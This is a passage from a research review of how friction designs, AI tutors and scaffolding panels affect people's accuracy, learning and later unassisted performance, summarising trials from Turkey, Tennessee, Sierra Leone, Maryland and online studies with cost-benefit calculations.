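Take some invented values: x = 0.20, q = 0.5, y = 0.05 and r = 0.4. If the assistant is right on 60 of 100 questions, friction makes the user reject 8 more of the 40 wrong answers and correct 4 of them. It also makes the user reject 3 more of the 60 right answers and get 1.8 of those wrong, on average. The net gain is 2.2 correct answers. The gain shrinks as the assistant improves:

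| Advice right | Correct answers gained per 100 | Correct answers lost per 100 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.8 | +2.2 |
| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 2.9 | −2.7 |

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point:

p = xq / (xq + y(1 − r)) = 0.10 / 0.13 ≈ 0.77

In this example, friction makes users reject both wrong and right advice more often, but the increase is four times as large for wrong advice. Even so, friction lowers accuracy once the assistant is right more than about 77% of the time.

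In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, friction raised people's accuracy in choosing which ingredient to remove by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. That puts the break-even point at 19/(19 + 5), so friction would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. For the complete replacement, the same calculation gives about 56%. These are rough estimates from rounded averages and could easily be some way off.

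The AI in that experiment was right 75% of the time, and the advice in Bo and colleagues' logic task was right half the time. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to measure overreliance, so they tend to test friction under conditions that favour it. On the everyday questions that a good assistant nearly always gets right, the same friction would probably do more harm than good.

At 95% accuracy, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so to break even, friction must do 19 times as much good per wrong answer as it does harm per right answer. With the other invented values unchanged, y would have to be below one percentage point. In the jar task, by contrast, leaving out the answer raised rejection of unhelpful advice by 28 points and of helpful advice by 24.

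Designers could add friction only to doubtful answers. Suppose an assistant is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and a detector flags 75 of its answers, 30 of which are wrong. With the invented values, friction on every answer would leave the user with about 24 fewer correct answers, while friction on only the flagged answers would add between one and two. This small benefit depends on a detector that finds more than half of the errors with few false alarms.

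The break-even point also depends on the user. With x and y unchanged, it rises to about 95% for a specialist who finds the right answer 90% of the time after rejecting wrong advice and 80% of the time after rejecting right advice. Friction gives people a chance to use their own judgment, so it helps more when that judgment is good. Teaching could therefore make friction more useful.

The formula counts every mistake equally, but a doctor who accepts a wrong dose may do far more harm than one who replaces a good suggestion with a slightly worse one. If mistakes of the first kind were six times as harmful, friction with the invented values would prevent about as much harm as it caused, even at 95%.

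It also leaves out time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 questions adds up to 50 minutes. With an assistant that is right 60% of the time, the wait leads to 2.2 more correct answers, or about 23 minutes of waiting for each one.

Finally, it leaves out learning. If users learn from the effort, q and r will rise, and so will their unassisted performance. It could then be reasonable to accept some lost accuracy today to build a skill, as it is in any kind of practice. But a designer who relies on this argument needs evidence that users do learn.

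### Who benefits

Friction seems to help most the people who already enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). Buçinca and colleagues found this on the harder part of their meal task but not on the easier part, and the psychiatric experiment's results also suggest it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, these people also gained more from the AI's explanations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which they benefited more from an AI that explained its reasoning without recommending a decision.

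Friction may be least helpful to the people who defer most. In the experiments in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people could choose whether to consult an AI. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 points when the AI was wrong. Across the experiments, people followed the AI more closely if they trusted AI more, had a lower need for cognition, or scored lower on reasoning ability.

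If friction makes one user only 5 points more likely to reject wrong advice, instead of 20, and the other values in the break-even formula stay the same, the break-even point falls from 77% to about 45%. Friction that helps the average user could therefore make this one worse off.

The evidence is still thin, but if the pattern holds, optional friction might not help, because the people most likely to turn it on would probably have checked the answer anyway.

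### Repetition and switching

In most of these experiments, people encountered the friction only a few times. Chen and Gero's participants used each design for a single paragraph, and half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in under ten minutes. Someone who sees the same prompt 20 times a day may stop reading it. If so, x and y would both shrink towards zero, and the prompt would only slow the person down.

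The best evidence that friction loses its effect with repetition comes from computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them, although changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. Bo and colleagues expect their reminder to lose its effect in the same way, which they call alarm fatigue, but they did not test this. They suggest showing the reminder only where errors are common.

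However, people don't tune out every kind of friction. Users of one sec, an app that delays the opening of other apps, were still opening their chosen apps less after six weeks. But they had set up the delays themselves because they wanted to use those apps less, whereas most people who open an assistant want its answer.

Friction may also drive users away. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, an expert named Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may tolerate friction when the stakes are high, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. This is an opinion, and none of the experiments above measured how many people would switch, because none offered participants a rival assistant without friction.

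Limited evidence suggests that people try to avoid friction. One of Chen and Gero's participants gave up on the disappearing text and wrote the paragraph unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot, about a third of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway. Losing the least patient users would also distort a developer's own figures. Those who remained would be more careful on average, so overreliance would appear to fall even if the friction had changed nobody's behaviour.

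## Do assistants that tutor instead of answering leave users more capable?

Tutoring is meant to improve people's judgment, not just prompt them to use it. Developers make an AI tutor by instructing a language model to hold back the answer and lead the user to it with hints or questions. If this works, people should do better on a later test they take alone. In randomised trials, the results have ranged from lower grades to gains of about a third of a standard deviation. Much seems to depend on whether students work with the tutor, and many don't.

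### Hints in place of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the Turkish school trial mentioned earlier, compared a tutor with an ordinary chatbot. Nearly 1,000 high school students practised maths problems with their textbook and course notes, then took an exam with no help. While practising, one group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

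During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than a control group that had only a textbook and notes, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group, while the GPT Base group scored 17% lower.

GPT Tutor therefore avoided the chatbot's harm, but it didn't leave students measurably better at maths, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. The trial can't show that the hints alone prevented the harm, because the tutor also had the teachers' input.

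### A tutor that students rarely used

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested a tutor for much longer and in ordinary school conditions. Their trial covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. The schools already held daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for students who had fallen behind in maths. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises and videos. Those students also had Khanmigo, the site's AI tutor, which asks guiding questions and doesn't supply answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools also included some maths software.

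Scores on the district's regular maths test rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year, when students practised more. Reviews of human tutoring report an average effect of around 0.3 standard deviations.

Khanmigo probably contributed little of this gain. Students in the trial gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found gains of 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't directly show how much each contributed.

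Records of students' messages also suggest a small role. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to their exercises in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. These were the messages they sent:

| Type of message | Share |
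|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and other low-effort replies | 12.6% |
| Jokes, chat and other unrelated messages | 9.3% |

The students' short answers are hard to interpret. They may reflect little effort, but a tutor's questions also invite short answers. The bigger problem is that most mistakes never led to a conversation.

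Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, reads the trial more favourably. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he emphasises an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. This estimate adjusts for students who left the remedial sessions during the year, and Oreopoulos and Low note that it is too high if those students kept some of the benefit. It also covers the whole programme, including the exercises. It is therefore reasonable evidence for supervised practice, which cost only about $15 per student per year, but provides little evidence about the tutor.

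Other schools have had similar trouble. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring programme. Students were meant to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

### Lessons built around a tutor

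Students used a tutor much more in a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers made it part of the lesson. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in Google's Gemini assistant, for half their maths lessons over eight weeks.

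The teacher prepared questions and opening prompts for each of these lessons, and began by explaining what the class would learn. Students then worked through the material in pairs with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer. Afterwards the teacher led a class discussion and summed up the main points.

Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, three more than the researchers had asked for. Only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers, and 97.4% of messages were on topic. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4%. At the end of the trial, the classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

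Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. A more serious limitation is that the other classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain could come partly from working in pairs, more careful preparation or the excitement of new devices. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain. Google and Fab AI describe the intervention as a combination of teaching methods and technology, and consider the teachers essential.

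The setting may also have helped. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low point out that educational software tends to have larger effects where it replaces weak teaching. They also describe a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools in which two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, raised students' progress by about 0.36 standard deviations.

University teachers have also had some success with AI they designed for their own courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), these tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students mostly sat on paper under supervision. The plausible range is again wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Because the instructors designed their own tools, the average doesn't show which designs worked.

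Teachers also set the work in a study of Goblins, a maths practice website whose AI tutor talks students through problems. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that about 6,000 middle school students in Arizona had access to it for a year. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standardised test than similar students who used it less or not at all. More motivated students may have practised more, so this doesn't show that Goblins helped. But half of the students reached two problems a week, while a rule of thumb Barshay mentions is that only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

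### A course assistant and lower grades

Jing Liu, who led the Goblins study (and is not the Liu of the fractions experiments), also ran a university trial with a much worse result. Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The trial included 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, who taught 2,379 students in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly chose half the instructors to add a GPT-4o assistant to their course websites. The assistant could search material that the instructor had selected.

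Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this estimate was less certain. The estimated losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university as among other students.

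These effects are large, but they are poor evidence about tutoring. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) notes from the full paper that only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. The assistant gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. Of all requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and just 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

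The low usage also makes it hard to believe the assistant itself lowered grades this much. If it affected only the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which would put an average student in the bottom 1% of the class.

Most of the gap probably has other causes. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how much they use the course website, and with only about 15 instructors in each group, these differences may not have averaged out. Announcing an official assistant could also have encouraged students to use other chatbots, and the researchers could not observe that use. Although the trial hardly tested a tutor, it is a reason not to add an assistant to a course and hope that students will learn from it.

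### Questions after every mistake

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested a tutor that students did not have to seek out. They recruited 400 American adults online who had failed a maths problem about fencing a field, and gave them three similar practice problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y, and a 10-foot gate needs no fence. The fence covers the perimeter minus the gate, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

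Everyone had to attempt each problem before getting one of four kinds of feedback, to which the researchers had assigned them at random:

- The correct equation, with no explanation.
- The correct equation, a diagram and a general explanation that was the same for everyone.
- All of that plus, after a mistake, two or three sentences in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash explained the person's own error.
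- A conversation in which Gemini withheld the equation and asked questions until the person found it. If they hadn't found it after six replies, Gemini gave it to them.

One participant left out a whole side of the dog yard and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered correctly. It then asked how the gate would change that, and the participant removed the whole side again. When the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, the participant saw the mistake and wrote the correct equation.

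Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutoring would waste time, because practice with simple feedback already works well and a tutor that misjudged what someone knew might replace one question they couldn't answer with several. But people in the tutoring group corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) during the conversations and did better than expected on the test that followed. Nobody had help on the test, which had three harder problems of the practised types, one of the type that everyone had failed at the start, and one that combined several types.

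| Feedback | Practised types | Original type | Combined problem | Minutes of practice | Frustration, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| General and personal explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Tutoring | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 | 2.5 |

On the practised problem types, the tutored group scored 0.24 standard deviations above the average of the two groups that read explanations, but it did no better than any other group on the other two problems.

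The advantage is uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it depends heavily on the low score of the group given personal explanations. That group saw everything the general-explanation group saw and more, so its lower score may be due to chance. Tutoring beat the general explanation alone by six percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 100.

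Tutoring also took nearly twice as long. In the extra six minutes, people in the other groups could have done two or three more problems, which might have taught them as much. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect tutoring to remain the better use of time for people with many gaps in their knowledge.

The effect on people's experience was clearer. Tutored people practised for longer than people who read explanations, but found the session less frustrating, less demanding and more interesting. The friction designs that Chen and Gero tested increased people's workload, so extra effort seems easier to accept when it helps people make progress. In the tutoring group, people who corrected more of their errors were also less frustrated and scored higher on the test. That fits the researchers' view that overcoming mistakes motivates people, though ability could also explain it, since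 more able people would correct more errors.

People's ratings were not a reliable guide to how much they had learned. They rated explanations as more helpful than seeing only the correct equation, but did not learn reliably more from them. A developer who chose features by user ratings could add personalized explanations that teach nothing extra.

It isn't clear which part of the tutoring helped. The tutored group got another try at each problem, smaller questions, comments on their mistakes and encouragement, while the others got none or only one of these. Asher and colleagues point out that a program could offer repeated tries without AI, and that people could write the smaller questions in advance for common errors.

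### Why some tutors work better than others

The trials differ in when students got help, who started the conversation, what the teacher did and how much students already knew. No trial varied all of these factors, so comparing the trials can only suggest which factors matter.

Asher and colleagues argue that students should always attempt a problem before getting help. Their experiment can't confirm this, because all four groups had to attempt the problems first. The maths experiment by Harsh Kumar and colleagues supports their view, since students learned more from explanations when they had tried the problem first. But a trial by Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke suggests otherwise. In it, 334 university students studied an economics text for 25 minutes before an exam that paid them for good results. Some had an AI tutor the whole time, and others got it only after studying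 alone. Having the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, and students who had it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait.

The difference may come from the task. Someone solving a problem can learn from their mistakes, but someone reading about an unfamiliar idea may have nothing to attempt yet, so making them wait for an explanation just leaves them confused for longer.

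Whether the student or the tutor starts the conversation seems to matter more. A reactive tutor waits until a student asks for help, while a proactive one steps in when the student makes a mistake. Khanmigo was reactive for most of the Tennessee trial, and students who made mistakes rarely asked it anything. Asher and colleagues' tutor was proactive, as was the one in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 students in five British schools. In that trial, a chat opened when a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding. An AI model drafted the tutor's messages, and a human tutor checked each one and approved the vast majority unchanged. These students did at least as well as those whose human tutor wrote the messages without AI.

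But displaying the tutor isn't enough. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by default shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. An open chat window is easy to ignore, whereas Asher and colleagues' tutor asked about the mistake the person had just made, before they moved on to the next problem.

Even when students get AI help with their mistakes, the gains can be small. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students, also in Hamilton County. Students with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions than students whose practice software had no AI, but they got a larger share of those questions right. Oreopoulos and Low describe the effect on a short test a week later as positive but small and imprecise.

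A proactive tutor also has to keep teaching as the conversation goes on. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of ten freely downloadable models, found that teaching failures, such as giving away too much and reinforcing misunderstandings, rose from 17.7% to 77.8% as conversations grew longer. The models were fairly small, and the results from Sierra Leone suggest that stronger ones are better at withholding answers. But a developer who tests only a tutor's first reply could miss most of its failures.

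Having a teacher in the room doesn't explain the results either, since the Tennessee sessions had one for every four to eight students. But Khanmigo was optional there, while in Sierra Leone the teacher planned the lesson around Gemini and discussed the work afterwards, and in Arizona teachers assigned the problems. Teachers may matter mostly because they get students to do the work.

If so, an AI tutor should also do well without a teacher when people have set aside time for it. *StudentBench* (2026) offers some support. It randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors planned the lessons, taught them by text and wrote the practice problems. Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from the human tutors.

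The evidence on who benefits is inconsistent. In Sierra Leone, students who started with stronger maths gained more. The effect grew by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in starting level, which implies a gain of roughly 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below it. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker students back. In Tennessee, the effect did not clearly depend on students' starting level, but all of them started out behind.

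Asher and colleagues found no clear difference in learning either, and tutoring did more to make the session feel less demanding for people with lower starting scores. But the study excluded everyone who could already solve the first problem. The researchers expect tutoring to help most with problems slightly too hard for the student, because reading the answer is quicker on easy problems and even the tutor's smaller questions will be too difficult on very hard ones.

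### People who only want the task done

Nearly all the people in these trials were in a lesson, preparing for an exam or taking part in a study about learning, but most people who use an assistant at work want a finished email or a working formula. If students in a compulsory maths session ignored a tutor after most of their mistakes, busy adults probably will too.

Even students often want just the answer. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of American college students in science and technology, in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Asher and colleagues kept this shortcut out of their study, but the developer of a public assistant has no such control. Their participants had agreed to spend about 20 minutes learning for $4, the tutor would not give them the answer straight away,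 and the researchers excluded ten people whose typing suggested they had help from another AI.

Wanting just the answer is often reasonable. Suppose an assistant can write a spreadsheet formula in one minute, or teach someone to write it in seven. If knowing how saves half a minute each use, it takes 12 uses to make up the extra six minutes. The lesson is probably worthwhile for someone who builds such spreadsheets every week, but not for someone who needs the formula once a year. The calculation changes if the person has to check the assistant's formulas.

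People may be willing to learn this way if someone shows them how. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes a Chilean trial in which undergraduates taking econometrics had an AI assistant designed for their course. Emails encouraging them to use it before the midterm increased its use but did not improve their results. Before the final exam, the researchers sent a randomly chosen group three emails suggesting that they ask the assistant to act as a tutor, explain one step at a time, set practice questions and look for mistakes in their reasoning. That group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

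The assistant was the same before both exams, so the difference seems to have come from what students asked it to do. They could still get a plain answer whenever they wanted one, so this approach is easier to imagine in a general assistant than refusing to give answers. But these students had an exam coming up, and someone who will never have to do the task alone has less reason to follow such advice.

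The trials also measured whether people got better at a subject such as maths or economics, not whether they got better at spotting an assistant's mistakes. The two skills overlap, because someone who has learned to set up the fence equation can see that x + 2y = 500 is wrong, whoever wrote it. But people ask assistants about many subjects they will never study, and for those they would need some way to judge an answer they could not have produced themselves.

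## Do taught skills last and carry over to new tasks?

To judge an assistant's answers, people have to remember what they learned long after the lesson, often in situations unlike it. Experiments with assistants rarely run long enough to test this, so the best evidence on whether learning lasts comes from other lessons that behavioural scientists followed up after weeks or months. Some of these lessons affected what people did nine months later, but within a month people had also forgotten much of what they learned.

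### Remembering a frequency tree

One of Herzog and Hertwig's examples of a boost is training people to turn probabilities into frequencies, as the doctor did in the sepsis example. They cite a 2001 computer tutorial by the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer that takes less than two hours. In *Explaining computation of predictive values* (2004), Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues report that people taught with frequency trees reached 100% correct solutions three months later, compared with 57% for those taught with probability trees. The sample was small and mostly medical students.

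Steckelberg and colleagues had less success with 184 students who had never studied statistics. About half worked through a printed tutorial on the frequency tree, while the others learned to put the same numbers in a two-by-two table. Everyone then solved five problems about what a positive medical test means. In the tree group, 59% got at least four right. Four weeks later, without the tutorial, only 26% of those who came back got at least four of five new problems right. If everyone who stayed away had forgotten the method, the figure would be 20%. The table group did about as well as the tree group both times.

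The researchers also checked which step people had forgotten. These are the tree group's results across all the problems:

| | Training session | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Put the numbers in the right places | 78% | 63% |
| Did the right calculation with them | 65% | 21% |

In the sepsis example, most of these students could still have worked out that 8 patients with sepsis and 9 without it have the symptoms, but they no longer knew to divide 8 by 17. Their most common identifiable mistake was to divide the number of patients with the disease by the number with the symptoms, which would give 10/17, or 59%. Some divided 8 by 10 and got 80%, the same wrong answer the untrained doctor gives.

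It isn't clear why the two tutorials had such different results. Medical students may find the problems easier, and may meet similar ones in their courses between the lesson and the test. But medical students who took a classroom course, also described by Steckelberg and colleagues, answered only 47% correctly after two months.

How long a skill lasts also depends on how it is taught. Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* describes an experiment in which 113 students learned either the formula or one of three ways to lay out frequencies. All four groups did equally well straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the formula solved fewer problems than the others. Testing only on the day of the lesson would have missed this difference.

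### Opioid risks, nine months later

Changes in behaviour can last longer than that. Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks*, recruited 300 German patients who had taken strong opioids for chronic non-cancer pain for at least three months. Long-term use carries risks such as falls and addiction, and there is little evidence that it helps such patients. At the start, 91% of the patients thought the benefits outweighed the harms.

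Half the patients saw a fact box, a table showing how many of 100 people benefit from the drugs and how many are harmed. The others saw the same figures in a simulation, where they could watch the benefits and harms change as the months of treatment passed. Nobody could move on for the first three minutes. Nine months later, 241 patients reported what they had done since:

| | Fact box | Simulation |
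|---|---|---|
| Stopped taking strong opioids | 7% | 15% |
| Reduced them | 34% | 42% |
| Changed nothing | 59% | 43% |
| Started another therapy | 27% | 40% |

The simulation changed behaviour more than the fact box did, although the fact box taught the numbers slightly better. Straight after the lesson, patients who saw the fact box correctly estimated 59% of the benefits and harms, compared with 53% for those who saw the simulation. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that watching the harms build up over time motivated people to look for alternatives.

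These results don't show that the patients had kept a skill. The researchers never retested them on the numbers, and a patient who stops taking a drug in the first month may still be off it in the ninth without remembering why. The lesson would then have worked like the letter that persuades someone to buy an efficient light bulb. The study also had no comparison group without a lesson, and nearly a quarter of the patients already wanted to change their opioid use, so some would probably have cut down anyway. Patients reported all the drug use figures themselves.

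*Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* describes a similar comparison among 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists. The simulation and the fact box taught the doctors the numbers about equally well. Nine months later, doctors who had seen the simulation reported prescribing opioids at lower rates than those who had seen the fact box. But the survey first showed them the figures they had said they intended to prescribe and then asked them to adjust those figures, so some may have left them largely unchanged.

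### Forgetting and practice

Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied forgetting more directly in 2025, using lessons that "inoculate" people against misinformation. These lessons warn people about a manipulative technique, such as stirring up fear, and show them a weak example so that they recognise the technique later. The protection faded sooner for games than for texts or videos, which could still work after a month. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson restored some of the protection, which suggests that it had faded largely because people forgot.

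Using a skill also refreshes it. People remember something better if they recall it than if they reread it, and practice spread over several days works better than the same amount in one sitting. A doctor who draws a frequency tree every week gets both benefits without a booster session. Steckelberg and colleagues' students probably had no reason to draw one between the two sessions.

This is especially a problem for an assistant that both teaches and answers. Suppose it teaches the doctor to draw the tree and then works out every probability the doctor asks for. Even if the lesson is excellent, the doctor never has to recall it. But the doctor does practice writing requests to the assistant every day. We therefore expect people to keep their skill at directing an assistant longer than the skills it replaces, though nobody has compared the two over time.

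### Panels that ask for a plan

The most detailed test so far of whether an assistant's lessons carry over to new tasks concerns the skill of directing the assistant. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 American workers write two briefs with OpenAI's GPT-5.3, one advising a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week and the other advising a company on how to introduce hybrid working. Half the participants started with each topic.

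Everyone had a chat window beside an editable document. For the first brief, 153 people also had a scaffold that worked in two steps:

1. After the person typed a request, a panel asked them to specify the goal: the message, the reader, what the reader should take away, the main aim, and how much detail to include.
2. Another panel broke the task into parts. It offered ways to analyse the question, possible structures for the brief, and concerns to address.

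The AI generated the options in the panels from the person's request, so they fitted the task, and then wrote a draft based on the person's choices. The other 144 people could plan the same way, but nothing prompted them to. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs on seven qualities, such as the strength of the argument and the feasibility of the plan. People who used the panels scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the first brief than those who did not. They still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the second brief, which they wrote without the panels, so the average person who had used the panels did better than about 58% of those who had not.

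| | Had panels for the first brief | Never had panels |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on first brief | 28 | 16 |
| Minutes spent on second brief | 11 | 11 |
| Quality of prompts for second brief, out of 39 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled topic of first brief three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled topic of second brief three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The panel group spent about 11 extra minutes once, and took no longer than the others on the second brief. They also wrote better prompts for it, with clearer goals and more definite steps, which is a plausible reason their briefs were better. By chance, the control group had more daily AI users (53% against 39%) and more people with postgraduate degrees, so the panel group's lead probably doesn't come from greater prior experience.

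However, people liked the tool less with the panels. They rated the AI as less helpful, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and felt less in control. Their workload was higher on the first brief (4.7 against 4.0 out of 10), but not clearly higher on the second. Some complained about having to specify everything in a short time. Others found it hard to choose between goals, such as being persuasive and appealing to emotion. Kewenig and colleagues compare this to classroom research in which students learned more from active lessons but felt they had learned less.

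### How far to trust the writing results

The improvement in the second brief is small and uncertain. The two groups differed by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.14. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. All participants wrote both briefs in one session, so they may simply have remembered the questions from the panels a few minutes earlier.

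GPT-5.4's scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The humans scored 117 of the briefs, and the researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten of these as scoring examples. On the other 107, the humans gave the panel group a much larger lead than GPT-5.4 did, about 0.4 points for both the first and the second brief. This makes it less likely that the effect came only from GPT-5.4's scoring. But the humans saw the briefs with their original formatting, which the researchers had removed for GPT-5.4, and the panel group had used more headings. Layout is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the panel group's lead in the human scores was largest for the feasibility of the plans.

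The prompt scores for the second brief also need careful interpretation, because the researchers gave zero to the 40% of participants who pasted in much of the task description as their prompt. This group included 37% of the panel group and 44% of the control group. Among everyone else, the averages work out to about 23 points for the panel group and 20 for the control group, so the difference doesn't come only from the pasting. A clear task description can be a good prompt, and pasting it in doesn't show that someone accepted a bad draft, so Kewenig and colleagues go too far in calling the pasting overreliance "in its most complete form".

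In the memory test, people only had to say what each brief had been about. After three days, more than half of the control group could not do this for the first brief. People who had used the panels had spent much longer on that brief, which could be enough to explain why they remembered it. Extra time can't directly explain their advantage on the second topic, but the scoring might. An answer naming the other brief's topic also counted as correct, in case people had confused the order, so someone who remembered only the first topic could get credit for both. Only 159 people took the test, about half of each group.

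The most important limit is that the researchers removed the panels but left the AI, which could still write the whole second brief. The results therefore show some short-term skill in directing an assistant, not better unassisted performance. They also don't show that people became better at judging what the assistant wrote, because the researchers planted no errors for them to find. A person can specify a brief's reader, goal and structure and still miss an invented statistic in the draft.

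### Playing without the assistant

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes two studies in which people solved a puzzle from the end of a board game with help from GPT-5.5, then tried similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the model the best move each time so that its mistakes would not distort the results. The model coached people but would simply name the move if asked.

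One study used Othello, a game in which players trap each other's discs to change their colour. The 111 people with the assistant finished the first puzzle with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the 100 people without it. Both groups usually lost because the computer opponent played perfectly. Everyone played the next two puzzles alone, and the people who had been helped on the first were ahead by an average of a quarter of a disc, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They still felt more successful on these puzzles than the comparison group did.

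So the assistant had no measurable effect on people's skill, whereas the one in the fractions experiments did measurable harm. But what people typed to the assistant predicted how well they played later. The researchers sorted messages by whether people explained their own thinking or asked for the next move, then calculated how strongly each habit correlated with each score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, 0 no relationship, and a negative number that people with more of the habit tended to score lower.

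| Habit | Correlation with score with help | Correlation with score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Asking for moves was associated with better play while the assistant was available and worse play once it was removed, so anyone judging skill by the assisted scores would have picked the wrong people.

One player's conversation shows how thinking aloud might help. They wanted to place a disc next to an empty corner because it would win the most pieces, and argued that the opponent couldn't then take the corner. The assistant pointed out that the opponent could take it along a diagonal. The player had not realised that diagonals counted, and went on to get one of the best unassisted scores in the study. If they had just asked where to play, without explaining their reasoning, the assistant would not have seen the mistake.

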